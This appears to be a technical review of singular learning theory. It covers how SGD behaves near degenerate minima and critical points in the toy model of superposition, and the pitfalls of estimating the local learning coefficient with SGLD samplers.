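Corlouer and Macé studied how SGD behaves near degenerate minima in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. Their models have one or two parameters and multiply the input by a polynomial in those parameters. The first landscape had a quadratic minimum and a degenerate one, separated by a barrier. When the learning rate was high enough and the quadratic minimum sharp enough, runs crossed the barrier to the degenerate minimum, and the fraction still at the quadratic minimum fell exponentially with time. Batch size had much less effect. When both minima were degenerate, but to different degrees, no run left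 the less degenerate one during the simulations, even with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

Corlouer and Macé studied two-parameter losses with a line of minima, one point of which is more degenerate than the rest. When the loss was quadratic across the line, SGD zigzagged towards that point and slowed down as it approached. When the loss was flatter than quadratic across the line, SGD got stuck near the line and stayed at a constant distance from that point, although no barrier was in the way. In both cases, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on the more degenerate point as the number of examples grows.

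They attribute the difference to the shape of the gradient noise. In their models, the noise covariance near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian, so there is no noise along directions flatter than quadratic.

The loss x²y⁴ from the earlier examples shows both behaviours. If the prediction is xy² times the input, the gradient for each batch is a common factor times (y², 2xy). On the line x = 0, the first component is not zero, so noise pushes the run off the line, and the slope then moves it towards y = 0. On the line y = 0, both components are zero for every batch, however noisy the labels, so the run cannot move. Corlouer and Macé caution that their models are very far from real networks, and that the conditions for this link between noise and the Hessian are not precisely known for more realistic models.

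Saddles can be degenerate too, and *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) argues that they can slow SGD even where there is no barrier. Near an ordinary saddle, a small displacement grows exponentially. Near a degenerate one it can grow much more slowly, because the loss falls only through higher-order terms. Starting near the saddle of (ab − 1)², the loss took about 2 units of time to halve. With the three-layer loss (abc − 1)² and all parameters again starting at 0.01, halving takes about 50. Starting from 0.001 raises these times to about 3 and 500.

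At a constant learning rate, the resulting curve is a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, and here the drop is a switch between singularities. Unlike in the slow phase of a river valley, the run makes almost no progress until it escapes the plateau. Cutting the learning rate during the plateau should therefore do little except remove the bouncing, whereas cutting it after a run has moved far down a river should reveal the improvement the run has accumulated.

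### Late training as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker model the late phase of SGD as a particle diffusing through a porous material such as soil. The pores are the low-loss regions of parameter space, and the LLC describes how their volume scales. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly the run spreads through the volume it can reach. Near critical points, the distance R that the weights have travelled after time t follows

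R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

In an ordinary random walk, distance from the start grows as time to the power ½. In experiments, the exponent was about 0.33 for a small language model with a million parameters, so training ten times longer would roughly double the distance. For an image classifier fine-tuned at a very low learning rate, the exponent was about 0.004, so training ten times longer would increase the distance by about 1%.

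The fits were close, with r² of 0.98 or higher for every model in their main comparison. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtained d_s by fitting the same power law to the observed distances. So the close fits support slow, power-law spreading but do not test whether the LLC controls it.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive a steady-state probability density proportional to exp(−γL/D), which is their tempered posterior. Here γ is a constant and D is an effective diffusion coefficient that depends on the LLC. The derivation requires large batches, a small learning rate, a single diffusion coefficient for all directions, an LLC that is roughly constant in the region, and the existence of a steady state. The version published at ICLR 2026 includes the last condition in its abstract and limits the result to "vanilla" SGD.

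To test the prediction, they trained a small network from 500 random starting points on a simple classification task and grouped the solutions into clusters. The share of SGD solutions in each cluster differed from the posterior's share. After the correction the two nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) of 0.009. This agreement is partly the result of tuning, because the correction depends on a length scale that they chose by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD solutions at different values.

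The theory describes a run that wanders within one region, so it can account for slow improvement before a drop. It doesn't cover the sudden drop itself, because a switch usually changes the LLC and the theory assumes that the LLC stays constant. In experiments on grokking, where performance on new data improves suddenly long after the network has fitted its training data, Hennick and De Baerdemacker saw the weights and the LLC jump abruptly together, and they note that their equation would need an extra term for such jumps. A sudden departure from slow, power-law movement is therefore a reason to suspect a switch, at least for SGD. With Adam, the distance travelled did not correlate with the LLC in the same way.

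### Does SGD seek out singular points?

The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* assumes that SGD behaves like Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with uniform random noise. In the long run, the probability of given parameters would then be proportional to exp(−βL), and most of the probability would lie near the most singular points. One commenter accepted that SGD would favour broad basins but knew of no mechanism that would draw it to points where several basins intersect.

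The argument's weak point is its assumption about noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) requires the noise to be constant and equal in all directions, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* requires it to vary slowly with the parameters. In Corlouer and Macé's models, the noise vanishes along the degenerate directions, where the argument most depends on it. The post's author calculated the learning rate that would make SGD match Bayesian inference on a language model's training data and called the result "a pretty bad prediction". For a billion parameters, batches of a million tokens and a trillion training tokens, his formula gives a rate in the thousands.

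Larsson's paper is the strongest reply to the objection because it identifies a mechanism. Take the loss x²y² and a noisy training run that stays close to the line y = 0. The average loss is the same at every x, but the valley widens towards the origin, where it crosses the line x = 0. The slope in the x direction therefore pulls the run towards the origin with a strength proportional to 1/x. In Larsson's heuristic calculation, the run reaches the crossing and stays there.

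SGD with noisy labels also moves towards this crossing. The loss depends only on the product xy, so the balancing rule for a² − b² applies, and on either axis balancing shrinks the nonzero parameter. The example that the forum commenters argued over therefore does contain a mechanism for this movement.

For the loss x⁴y⁴, uniform noise again pulls the run towards the crossing. But if the prediction is x²y² times the input, the SGD gradient is zero everywhere on the axes for every batch, so a run that reaches an axis stays there. Whether SGD moves towards singular points therefore depends on how the loss rises across the valley and on whether noise persists on the valley floor. Larsson lists noise proportional to the Hessian as a case his method does not immediately cover.

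Experiments haven't settled the question either. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that their SGD solutions tended to concentrate at lower LLCs, but they compared the endpoints of many runs. The pattern may arise only because random starting points lead to large regions more often.

*Dead Directions* (2026) tested whether inactive pairs of parameters reach the singular point (0, 0) exactly. In 45 measurements, they never did under SGD or a nearly equivalent setting, because the parameters kept fluctuating at the level of the gradient noise. Under settings close to Adam, 6.7% to 8.9% of the inactive coordinates reached it, because these settings divide by the size of recent gradients, which amplifies very small ones. Stopping just short of a singular point may make little practical difference, since a sampler with a low sampling strength can return nearly the same LLC estimate there as at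 the point itself.

Even where the pull exists, it takes roughly 1/η² steps to move the weights along the valley floor. It can explain a slow fall in the LLC or a gradual reduction in bouncing, but not a sudden drop in loss at a constant learning rate.

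## Testing the observables where the singularities are known: the toy model of superposition

The predictions for each event came from losses with two parameters. Testing them on a neural network requires knowing where its singularities are, which is unknown for most networks. Chen and colleagues worked out many critical points of a network with 18 parameters, so we know before any sampling whether two of its solutions share a valley.

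### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It is a version of the toy model of superposition, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The input is six numbers, called features. The network compresses them to two numbers and then produces six outputs, one per feature:

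f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and six columns. Each column W_i is a vector in the plane that represents one feature. The 12 weights and six biases give the model 18 parameters. Each example has one nonzero feature, whose size μ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the outputs and averaged over the examples.

When feature j has size μ, output i is the ReLU of μ(W_i · W_j) + b_i. It should equal μ if i = j and 0 otherwise. If two arrows are at least a right angle apart, their dot product is zero or negative, and the ReLU removes the interference between them. At most four arrows in the plane can all be this far apart. With five or six, neighbouring arrows interfere, and longer arrows with negative biases reduce the resulting error. The arrows of the regular 5-gon have length 1.17 and bias −0.28, and those of the 6-gon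 have length 1.32 and bias −0.62.

Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points of the loss, and they catalogued 18 families of critical points for this network. Their labels become easier to read in terms of what the network does with each feature:

- **Represented.** The feature has an arrow, and its output responds to it.
- **Dead.** The output is always 0. This adds 1/18, or 0.0556, to the loss.
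- **Averaged.** The arrow has length zero and the bias is 1/12, so the output is always 1/12. That is the feature's average value, since it is nonzero in one example out of six and then averages ½. This adds 0.0486 to the loss.

The number in a label is the number of corners in the polygon. Each plus sign stands for an averaged feature, and each minus sign stands for a 4-gon corner whose output is dead. Features with neither a corner nor a plus sign are also dead.

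| Critical point | Represented | Averaged | Dead | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5+ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Near these three points the loss is a sum of squares, so the LLC is half the number of directions that are not flat. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every product W_i · W_j unchanged, which gives one flat direction. The 6-gon has no other flat directions, so its LLC is 17/2.

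The 5-gon has three more flat directions, all belonging to the dead feature. That feature's bias can take any negative value, and its arrow can be any short vector. If the bias is −1, for example, any arrow up to 0.24 long doesn't change the loss. That leaves 14 directions that aren't flat and an LLC of 7. Representing the feature fixes all three parameters, which is why the 6-gon's LLC is 3/2 higher.

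The same three parameters become fixed in the 5+. The bias must be exactly 1/12, and the arrow must have zero length, because the output now fires on every example and any nonzero length adds error. The 5+ therefore has the same LLC as the 6-gon, although it has learned only the average of the sixth feature.

### The predicted and sampled transition

With these values, the two-term free energy equation for the change from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is n / log n = 1.5/0.02055, or about 73, which gives n of about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues predict 601.

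The difference comes from the constant term, which is the paper's estimate of the prior's effect. The prior is a standard normal distribution on every parameter, so it adds half the squared length of a solution's parameter vector to this term. That is 3.62 for the 5-gon and 6.38 for the 6-gon, whose arrows and biases are larger. The prior density at the 6-gon is therefore about 16 times lower, and the 6-gon needs about 150 more examples to make up for it.

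To check the prediction, they sampled from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard Markov chain method, using ten datasets of each size. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. In a version with five features, the samples likewise moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as the datasets grew, and the 4+ never held the most posterior mass, as the formula predicts.

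The agreement has an unresolved problem with a factor of ½. Chen and colleagues put it in front of the squared error when they define the probability of an example, but omit it from their loss. The free energy formula needs the loss in units of log-probability. Including the ½ halves the loss gap and moves the predicted transition to about 1,320 examples, twice the observed value. Their description of the sampler also refers to the definition with the ½. Either the sampler used the full squared error, or the constant term is far from the prior-only value and happens to compensate. With the ½ included, the constant term would have to be about −3.0 instead of +2.75 to give a transition at 650.

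The samples are also informative only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, many samples lie far from any known critical point. At 4,000 examples, most chains started in the 5+ region and rarely escaped, so the shares mainly reflected where the chains began. A sampler meant to explore the whole posterior can therefore get stuck in one of these valleys too.

### What SGD does on the same landscape

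For the training experiments, Chen and colleagues ran SGD on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started each run at a 4-gon with a little noise added, so that it would meet high-loss critical points early. They used 30 random seeds, and an appendix shows the seven runs they identify as having made a transition. In a second experiment they started 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100, and the losses again plateaued at the values of the known critical points.

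They observed four chains of transitions. The table gives the loss at each critical point, calculated from their formula, and their LLC estimates, obtained separately by sampling around the exact critical points.

| Chain | Loss | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4++−−− → 4+−− → 4− | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 | 1.9 → 2.1 → 3.0 |
| 4+−−− → 4−− | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| 4++−− → 4+− → 4 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 | 2.6 → 3.4 → 5.3 |
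| 4++− → 4+ → 5 → 5+ | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 | 4.1 → 5.8 → 7.7 → 9.9 |

In every step except the last step of the longest chain, one averaged feature becomes represented and the number of dead features stays the same. This follows from gradient descent. An averaged feature's output is active on every example, so its parameters keep receiving gradients, whereas a dead feature's output is 0 on every example, so no example changes its bias.

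The exception is the change from the 5-gon to the 5+, in which a dead feature becomes averaged. This change can happen only if the unused bias is close enough to zero for the output to fire on some examples. A run whose unused bias is well below zero stays at the 5-gon.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the LLC every 30 epochs. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimate, a pattern they named "opposing staircases". Levine has since used the name for the open question of whether the theory carries over to gradient descent.

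The estimates made during training were negative at the most degenerate critical points, because the sampler slid into regions of lower loss. For the separate estimates in the table, Chen and colleagues tuned the sampler's step size for each group of critical points and discarded chains that slid away. This removed the negative values, but the estimates were still too high, at 7.7 for the 5-gon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the 5+ (8.5) and 9.0 for the 6-gon (8.5). There are no exact theoretical values for the 4-gons in this network, because the loss there is not smooth enough for a single calculation to apply.

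The opposing staircases show that the run passes from one critical point to another in this network, but not that SGD trades off loss against the LLC as the posterior does. When all 18 critical points are listed in order of falling loss, the LLC estimates rise at every step but two, and both exceptions are within the sampling error. Any process that lowered the loss by moving between these points would therefore nearly always produce opposing staircases, however it selected the points.

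### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

According to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, every transition in training has a matching Bayesian transition at some sample size. Chen and colleagues propose it because the same critical points shape both processes, but they don't claim that it must hold.

The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. If the constant terms are negligible, a transition that lowers the loss must raise the LLC. And if a run makes several transitions in the same order as the posterior, each must lower the loss by less per unit of LLC than the one before. The longest chain satisfies both, though the loss falls by nearly the same amount per unit of LLC in the first two steps (about 0.029) before falling by 0.005 in the next.

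For most of the observed transitions, the free energy curves cross. The analysis was inconclusive for two, 4++−−− → 4+−− and 4+−−− → 4−−. The LLC estimates before and after each transition differ by only 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, while the spread between sampling chains is 0.8 to 1.0. If the estimates are taken at face value, the curves cross at about 23 and 14 examples, which is too few to expect a large-n formula to hold.

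These results support the hypothesis but are a weak test of it. The catalogue contains almost no pairs of critical points in which one has both lower loss and lower LLC, so a clear counterexample was unlikely to appear. The critical sample size also need not match the size of the training set.

For the longest chain in this network, the formula gives critical sample sizes of about 190, 380 and 1,600. SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5+ in runs with 1,000 examples. This change has a Bayesian antecedent, but by the formula the posterior at that sample size still favoured the 5-gon by about 30 to 1.

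By the formula, the 5+ also never holds the most posterior mass. The 6-gon overtakes the 5+ at about 200 examples, long before it overtakes the 5-gon. At 1,000 examples the 6-gon is favoured over the 5+ by about 50,000 to 1, yet no SGD run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a transition may be possible but very unlikely at any given step, for instance because of distance or a barrier.

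One reason, according to their calculations, is that the loss at the 5+ curves upwards in every direction except rotation, so once a run has settled there, its loss must rise before it can reach the 6-gon. The 5-gon with a clearly negative unused bias is also a local minimum. A training run can therefore finish on a plateau even though the posterior stopped concentrating there at a much smaller sample size, and a flat loss curve doesn't reveal this.

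### Long moves within a valley and short moves out of it

The unused bias of the 5-gon provides a direct test of the observables. If the sixth arrow has length zero, the sixth feature adds 1/18 to the loss for every bias b up to 0, and

(1 − 3b + 18b²)/18

for positive b. The loss is level on the negative side and then falls without any barrier to its lowest point at b = 1/12.

Moving the bias from −0.1 to −5 doesn't change the function the network computes, so both settings are on the same valley floor. Moving it from −0.1 to 1/12 is a switch, since the network reaches a singularity with a lower loss and an LLC higher by 3/2. The table also includes a half turn of the 5-gon and the two changes that lead to the 6-gon. Weight distances to the 6-gon are measured after rotating and relabelling the polygons to match as closely as possible.

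| Change | Event | Loss | LLC | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon, unused bias from −0.1 to −5 | Along the floor | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 5-gon, all arrows turned by 180° | Along the floor | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 5-gon with unused bias −0.1 to 5+ | Switch | −0.0069 | +1.5 | 0.18 |
| 5-gon to 6-gon | Switch | −0.0206 | +1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5+ to 6-gon | Switch | −0.0136 | 0 | 1.9 |

Measured by weight distance, one move along the floor is 27 times as long as the switch to the 5+. Both moves along the floor are longer than all three switches, so no threshold that treats longer moves as switches could separate them. Rescaling a network's weights produces the same kind of failure, but here changing a single parameter is enough to cause it.

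Plain SGD would not move the bias from −0.1 to −5, because the dead output's bias receives no gradient. It is more realistic to think of the pair as two runs that ended at different points on the same floor. Weight decay could connect the two points in the opposite direction, by pulling the bias from −5 towards zero. Someone comparing the final weights of two such runs might well think they were different solutions.

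The loss classifies every row correctly, but only because each row compares points exactly on a valley floor. Going from the 5-gon to the 5+ lowers the loss by only about a tenth, and a run could show a drop of that size while staying in the same valley if it bounced less after a cut in the learning rate.

The exact LLC gives the right answer for both moves of the unused bias. It does not detect the switch from the 5+ to the 6-gon, which is visible only in the loss. In that switch, the network stops guessing a constant for the sixth feature and starts representing it.

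The comparison between the 5-gon and the 5+ is less secure with estimates than with exact values. The sampled values were 7.7 and 9.9, with standard deviations between chains of 0.85 and 1.27. The gap of 2.2 is about one and a half times the combined spread, so a single chain at each checkpoint could easily give the wrong order. Averaging over several chains makes the difference clear.

The sampling strength also matters. For 1,000 examples, the default of n/log n is about 145. Its product with the loss gap of 0.0069 is almost exactly 1, so at this setting the difference in loss between the 5-gon's minimum and the 5+ has little effect on the sampler.

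The position of the unused bias can then affect the estimate even though it doesn't affect the LLC. With a localisation strength of 1, samples spread by about 1 along a flat direction. Around a checkpoint with a bias of −0.1, many of them would cross zero, where some would reach the lower loss of the 5+ and others would overshoot it into higher loss. Around a bias of −5, almost none would get that far. Two checkpoints on the same floor could therefore have different LLC estimates, although their exact LLCs are both 7. Repeating the estimation with stronger localisation should bring the two estimates closer together.

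### Later work on transition times

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used the toy model to study how long transitions take. He hypothesized that this time depends exponentially on the change in free energy between a transition's start and end. He based the hypothesis on the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy.

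Lakkapragada trained 60 models for 4,500 iterations each and estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints per run. To locate transitions, he smoothed the loss curve and looked for segments that accounted for at least 10% of the total drop in loss. The transition times formed three clusters, and the fitted line sloped upwards, contrary to the hypothesis. With a cruder method that skipped the smoothing, the line sloped downwards. He called the experiment inconclusive.

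The test also had a weakness in its physics, because the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, and the energy difference between the states is a poor guide to that height. For example, the 6-gon has a much lower free energy at 1,000 examples, but SGD never reaches it. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating free energy barriers as future work.

His result is most useful as a warning about detecting transitions from the loss curve. In the longest chain that Chen and colleagues observed, the total drop in loss is 0.091, so a 10% rule would require a drop of at least 0.0091. The switch from the 5-gon to the 5+ lowers the loss by only 0.0069, so the rule would miss it.

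## Estimating the learning coefficient along a run, and when a rise is an artefact

In the toy model of superposition, LLC estimates could be checked against exact values. Most networks have no known values, so the only evidence about the LLC is the estimate at each checkpoint. That estimate can rise as much when a run descends within one valley as when it switches singularities.

### From the volume law to an estimate

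As before, the estimate is

LLC estimate = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor nβ follows from the volume law. Suppose the checkpoint is a minimum with LLC λ and multiplicity 1, and the pull towards the checkpoint is weak. The volume of parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε is then proportional to ε^λ. The sampler weights each parameter setting by exp(−nβε), where ε is its excess loss, so the excess loss of the samples follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ. With a multiplicity of 2, the estimate is lower by about 1/log(nβ), which is 0.2 when nβ is 145.

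Lau and colleagues also derived the formula from the free energy. Watanabe had shown that when β = 1/log n, the average of n·L_n over the samples has the same leading terms as the free energy, n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n. Subtracting n·L_n(w*) and dividing by log n leaves λ, which is why the default is nβ = n/log n. The volume argument also allows other values of nβ, provided they are large enough for the volume law to hold, but they measure the valley at a different scale.

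### Drawing the samples

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at the checkpoint w* and changes the parameters at each step by

(s/2) · [−nβ · (gradient of the loss on a small batch) + γ · (w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance s

where s is the step size. The gradient moves the sample downhill, the γ term pulls it back towards the checkpoint, and the noise makes it explore. One step costs about as much as a step of SGD, and the batch losses computed along the way can double as the sampled losses. The price of using small batches is that SGLD has no guarantee of sampling the intended distribution exactly.

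Hoogland and colleagues published a guide to choosing the settings. They recommend:

- a step size large enough for the estimate to converge within each chain (one run of the sampler), but small enough to keep the chain from diverging;
- the smallest γ that still prevents chains from escaping to better optima;
- the largest β that works, up to 1/log n.

They don't use the default nβ because it grows with the dataset. A larger nβ requires a smaller step size, and eventually the gradient overwhelms the noise, so the sampler needs larger batches and longer chains. They replace n with the batch size, which for batches of 100 gives the value of about 22 mentioned earlier. They also advise testing the settings at several checkpoints, since settings that work well at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier in training.

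For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, which took about 200 GPU hours in total. For the regression transformer, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. Batch size made little difference, and neither did dataset size once it passed a threshold.

The main diagnostic is a trace that plots the running estimate against the number of sampling steps. A trace that explodes points to a gradient term that is too large, and one that is still climbing at the end points to a step size that is too small. A trace that keeps falling suggests that the chain has escaped to a region of lower loss.

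Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same random seed at every checkpoint, so all chains received the same batches and noise. This makes the curve smoother without making any single estimate more accurate. In the regression transformer, estimates with different seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. A rise of 2 or 3 between two checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence of a real change without several repeats.

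### Calibration on networks with known values

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear units in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the minima of these networks are highly degenerate, and a recent result by Aoyagi gives their learning coefficient exactly. The estimates matched the theoretical values on randomly generated networks of many sizes, up to 100 million parameters.

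The theoretical value is the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all global minima. Furman and Lau sampled around one randomly chosen minimum. They expected its LLC to be close to the global value, but say they aren't certain.

They also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, an established sampler that uses the whole dataset at each step. On a small ReLU network with 100 to 100,000 examples, the two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets.

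In both tests, the sampler started at the parameters that generated the data, which are exact minima of the population loss. The tests therefore support the estimator on the valley floor, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually sits above it.

### A descent that looks like a switch

Suppose a checkpoint is at height h above the valley floor and the sampler can slide down to the floor. The samples' average loss is then the floor's loss plus λ/(nβ), however high the checkpoint was. The checkpoint's own loss is the floor's loss plus h. The formula therefore gives

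LLC estimate ≈ λ − nβ·h

With 1,000 examples and the default β, nβ is about 145. If the run descends to the valley floor and its loss falls by 0.01, the estimate rises by 1.45, although the run is still in the same valley and λ has not changed. That rise is close to the real LLC difference of 1.5 between the 5-gon and the 6-gon in the toy model. A series of such descents would look exactly like opposing staircases, with the loss falling in steps as the estimated LLC rises.

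The figure of 1.45 is arithmetic from the formula, not a measurement. The closest published result seems to be an equation by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They calculate the estimate for a quadratic loss in one parameter when the sampler starts away from the minimum, and note that it becomes negative if the starting point is far enough away. For a direction with curvature κ, their equation becomes

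LLC estimate = ½ · nβκ/(nβκ + γ) − nβ·h·(1 − k²), with k = γ/(nβκ + γ)

Here k is the fraction of the original distance to the floor that remains, on average, because of the pull towards the checkpoint. When the pull is weak, k is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the simple one above. As the pull gets stronger, k approaches 1 and the artefact shrinks.

Hoogland and colleagues found that their estimates were stable throughout training when localisation was strong enough, and they leave the reason as an open question. The quadratic formula suggests that the estimates become stable because they become small, which isn't reassuring. A strong pull shrinks the artefact, but it also shrinks the first term, which should approach the LLC. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the ratio of the artefact to this term is nβh/λ when the pull is weak and twice that when it is strong.

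Bouncing between the valley walls produces the same artefact. When the noise is equal in all directions, the average height of the run is the LLC times ησ²/2, where η is the learning rate and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. Substituting this for h gives an estimate of about

λ · (1 − nβησ²/2)

If the bouncing halves the estimate to 0.5λ, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would raise it to 0.95λ, so it would nearly double while the run stayed in the same valley.

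In one of their main experiments, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. They concluded that these choices favour simpler networks. More bouncing would lower the estimates too. Most of the training losses had collapsed to zero, so they can't have been far above the valley floor. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes the default nβ about 4,600, so a loss only 0.001 above the floor could lower the estimate by 4.6.

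### Negative estimates

The LLC can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate means the samples had a lower average loss than the checkpoint. This happened in the toy model at the most degenerate critical points, where the sampler moved away. A positive estimate doesn't show that the checkpoint is at the valley floor. In a valley with an LLC of 50, samples at nβ = 145 have an average loss 0.34 above the floor. A checkpoint 0.1 above the floor would give an estimate of about 35, which looks normal.

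Ji and colleagues got negative estimates on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Their loss measured how well the model predicts closing brackets in nested sequences of brackets. They applied the usual sampler settings (nβ of 636 and 1,700, γ of 100) to the whole model and to five of its parts, at four checkpoints each. At every combination of settings, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative. At the smaller step size, the median was −172 at the lower nβ and −544 at the higher one, so the samples' loss was typically about 0.27 and 0.32 below the checkpoint's, respectively (the median divided by nβ).

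This happened because the sampler fine-tuned the model. Pythia was trained to continue ordinary text, so its checkpoints were never minima of the bracket loss, and the sampler's gradient term improved the model on the 128 sequences used. Estimating the LLC on data that differ from the training data is likely to cause this problem even at the end of training.

### Telling the artefact from a real rise

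The most useful test is to repeat the estimate at several values of nβ. The table compares a descent of 0.01 within a valley of LLC 7 with a switch from a valley of LLC 7 to one of LLC 8.5. It assumes weak localisation and, for the switch, that both checkpoints are on a valley floor.

| nβ | Estimates before and after the descent | Estimates before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 → 7.0 | 7.0 → 8.5 |
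| 145 | 5.6 → 7.0 | 7.0 → 8.5 |
| 500 | 2.0 → 7.0 | 7.0 → 8.5 |

The rise from the descent grows in proportion to nβ, while the rise from the switch does not depend on nβ. The estimates before the descent lie on a straight line when plotted against nβ. The line's slope is −0.01, so the height above the floor is 0.01, and its intercept is 7, which is the LLC.

In practice, as in the sloping valley, the estimate on the floor also depends on nβ, but the artefact grows faster with nβ. In the quadratic formula, when nβκ is much larger than γ, a direction's proper contribution is constant and the artefact grows in proportion to nβ. When nβκ is much smaller than γ, the proper contribution grows in proportion to nβ and the artefact in proportion to (nβ)².

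If a rise in the estimate scales with nβ, the sampler found points of lower loss near the earlier checkpoint, but those points may not belong to the same valley. In the toy model, a 5-gon whose unused bias is just below zero can reach the 5+, a different singularity, without crossing a barrier. Chains started at such a 5-gon could move into the 5+, and the estimate would then fall as nβ increases, just as it does when a checkpoint sits above the floor of its own valley.

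To find out which it is, one can first lower the checkpoint to the floor, by running gradient descent with a small learning rate on all the data until the loss stops falling, and then estimate the LLC at the endpoint. If the checkpoints before and after the loss drop end up at the same loss and the same estimate, the drop was probably a descent. This has its own failure modes:

- A checkpoint near a saddle will leave it during the descent, so the procedure can erase the very switch one is looking for. A plateau followed by a sudden drop during the descent is a warning sign.
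- Descent along quartic directions is slow, so a run can look settled long before it reaches the floor.
- A long descent on a small dataset fits that dataset's noise, as the sampler did with the bracket sequences.

Varying γ gives more evidence about whether a checkpoint is at a minimum. If it is, the estimate should barely change as long as γ is much smaller than nβ times the relevant curvatures. If it isn't, lowering γ lets the chains move further downhill, so the estimate falls. The sampled losses should also be compared with the checkpoint's loss on the same batches, because the loss on one small batch can be lower just because the batch is easier.

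Ji and colleagues remove the problem by changing the loss. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the modified model's predictions and the checkpoint's, instead of measuring how well the model fits the data. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum, so the estimate can't be negative. Similarly, Hoogland and colleagues speculated that the estimator during training may return the LLC of some other loss for which the current parameters are a critical point.

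However, the substitute loss, which compares predictions with the checkpoint's, doesn't always have the same LLC as the ordinary loss. Suppose the model's prediction is xy² times the input and the correct output is zero. At (1, 0), on the valley floor, the ordinary loss grows as y⁴ away from the floor, and its LLC is ¼. At (1, 0.1), slightly above the floor, the prediction is 0.01 times the input. The substitute loss for a checkpoint there is (xy² − 0.01)², up to a constant factor, and its LLC at that point is ½. Being slightly above the floor can therefore double the LLC of the substitute loss.

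### Undercounting at low sampling strength

A lower nβ reduces the off-floor artefact, but it also reduces the contribution of weakly curved directions. The estimate is in effect a soft count of directions, in which steep ones count fully and shallow ones hardly at all. For the valley of (ab − 1)², this creates a false difference between two points on the same floor, both with an LLC of ½:

| nβ/γ | Estimate at (1, 1), curvature 4 | Estimate at (10, 0.1), curvature 200 |
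|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a ratio of 0.1, the estimate would more than triple if a run moved along the floor from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), with no change in the loss, the LLC or the function. Noise usually moves a run the other way, towards (1, 1), which would lower the estimate.

Published experiments use very different ratios. The last column of this table gives the curvature at which a direction adds ¼ to the estimated learning coefficient, half of its full contribution.

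| Experiment | nβ | γ | Half-counted curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 22 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| ReLU network, Furman and Lau | 22 to 8,700 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.0001 |
| Pythia-1B with the usual settings, Ji and colleagues | 636 or 1,700 | 100 | 0.16 or 0.06 |

The values for the regression transformer are converted from the rescaled settings Hoogland and colleagues report. For the language model, they give γ as 100 in the text and 200 in their list of settings. Their language-model estimates therefore mostly reflect directions with curvatures of about 5 or more, and a direction whose curvature rose from 1 to 20 would look newly constrained.

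Rescaling the parameters before sampling helps with part of this. Furman and Lau found that the ReLU rescaling symmetry did not affect their estimates, provided they adjusted the sampler's step for each parameter. In the two-parameter valley, measuring changes relative to each parameter's size makes the curvature 4 everywhere on the floor. The two estimates then agree at any ratio, but at a ratio of 0.1 both are still 0.14 instead of ½.

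### How far the samples travel in a large model

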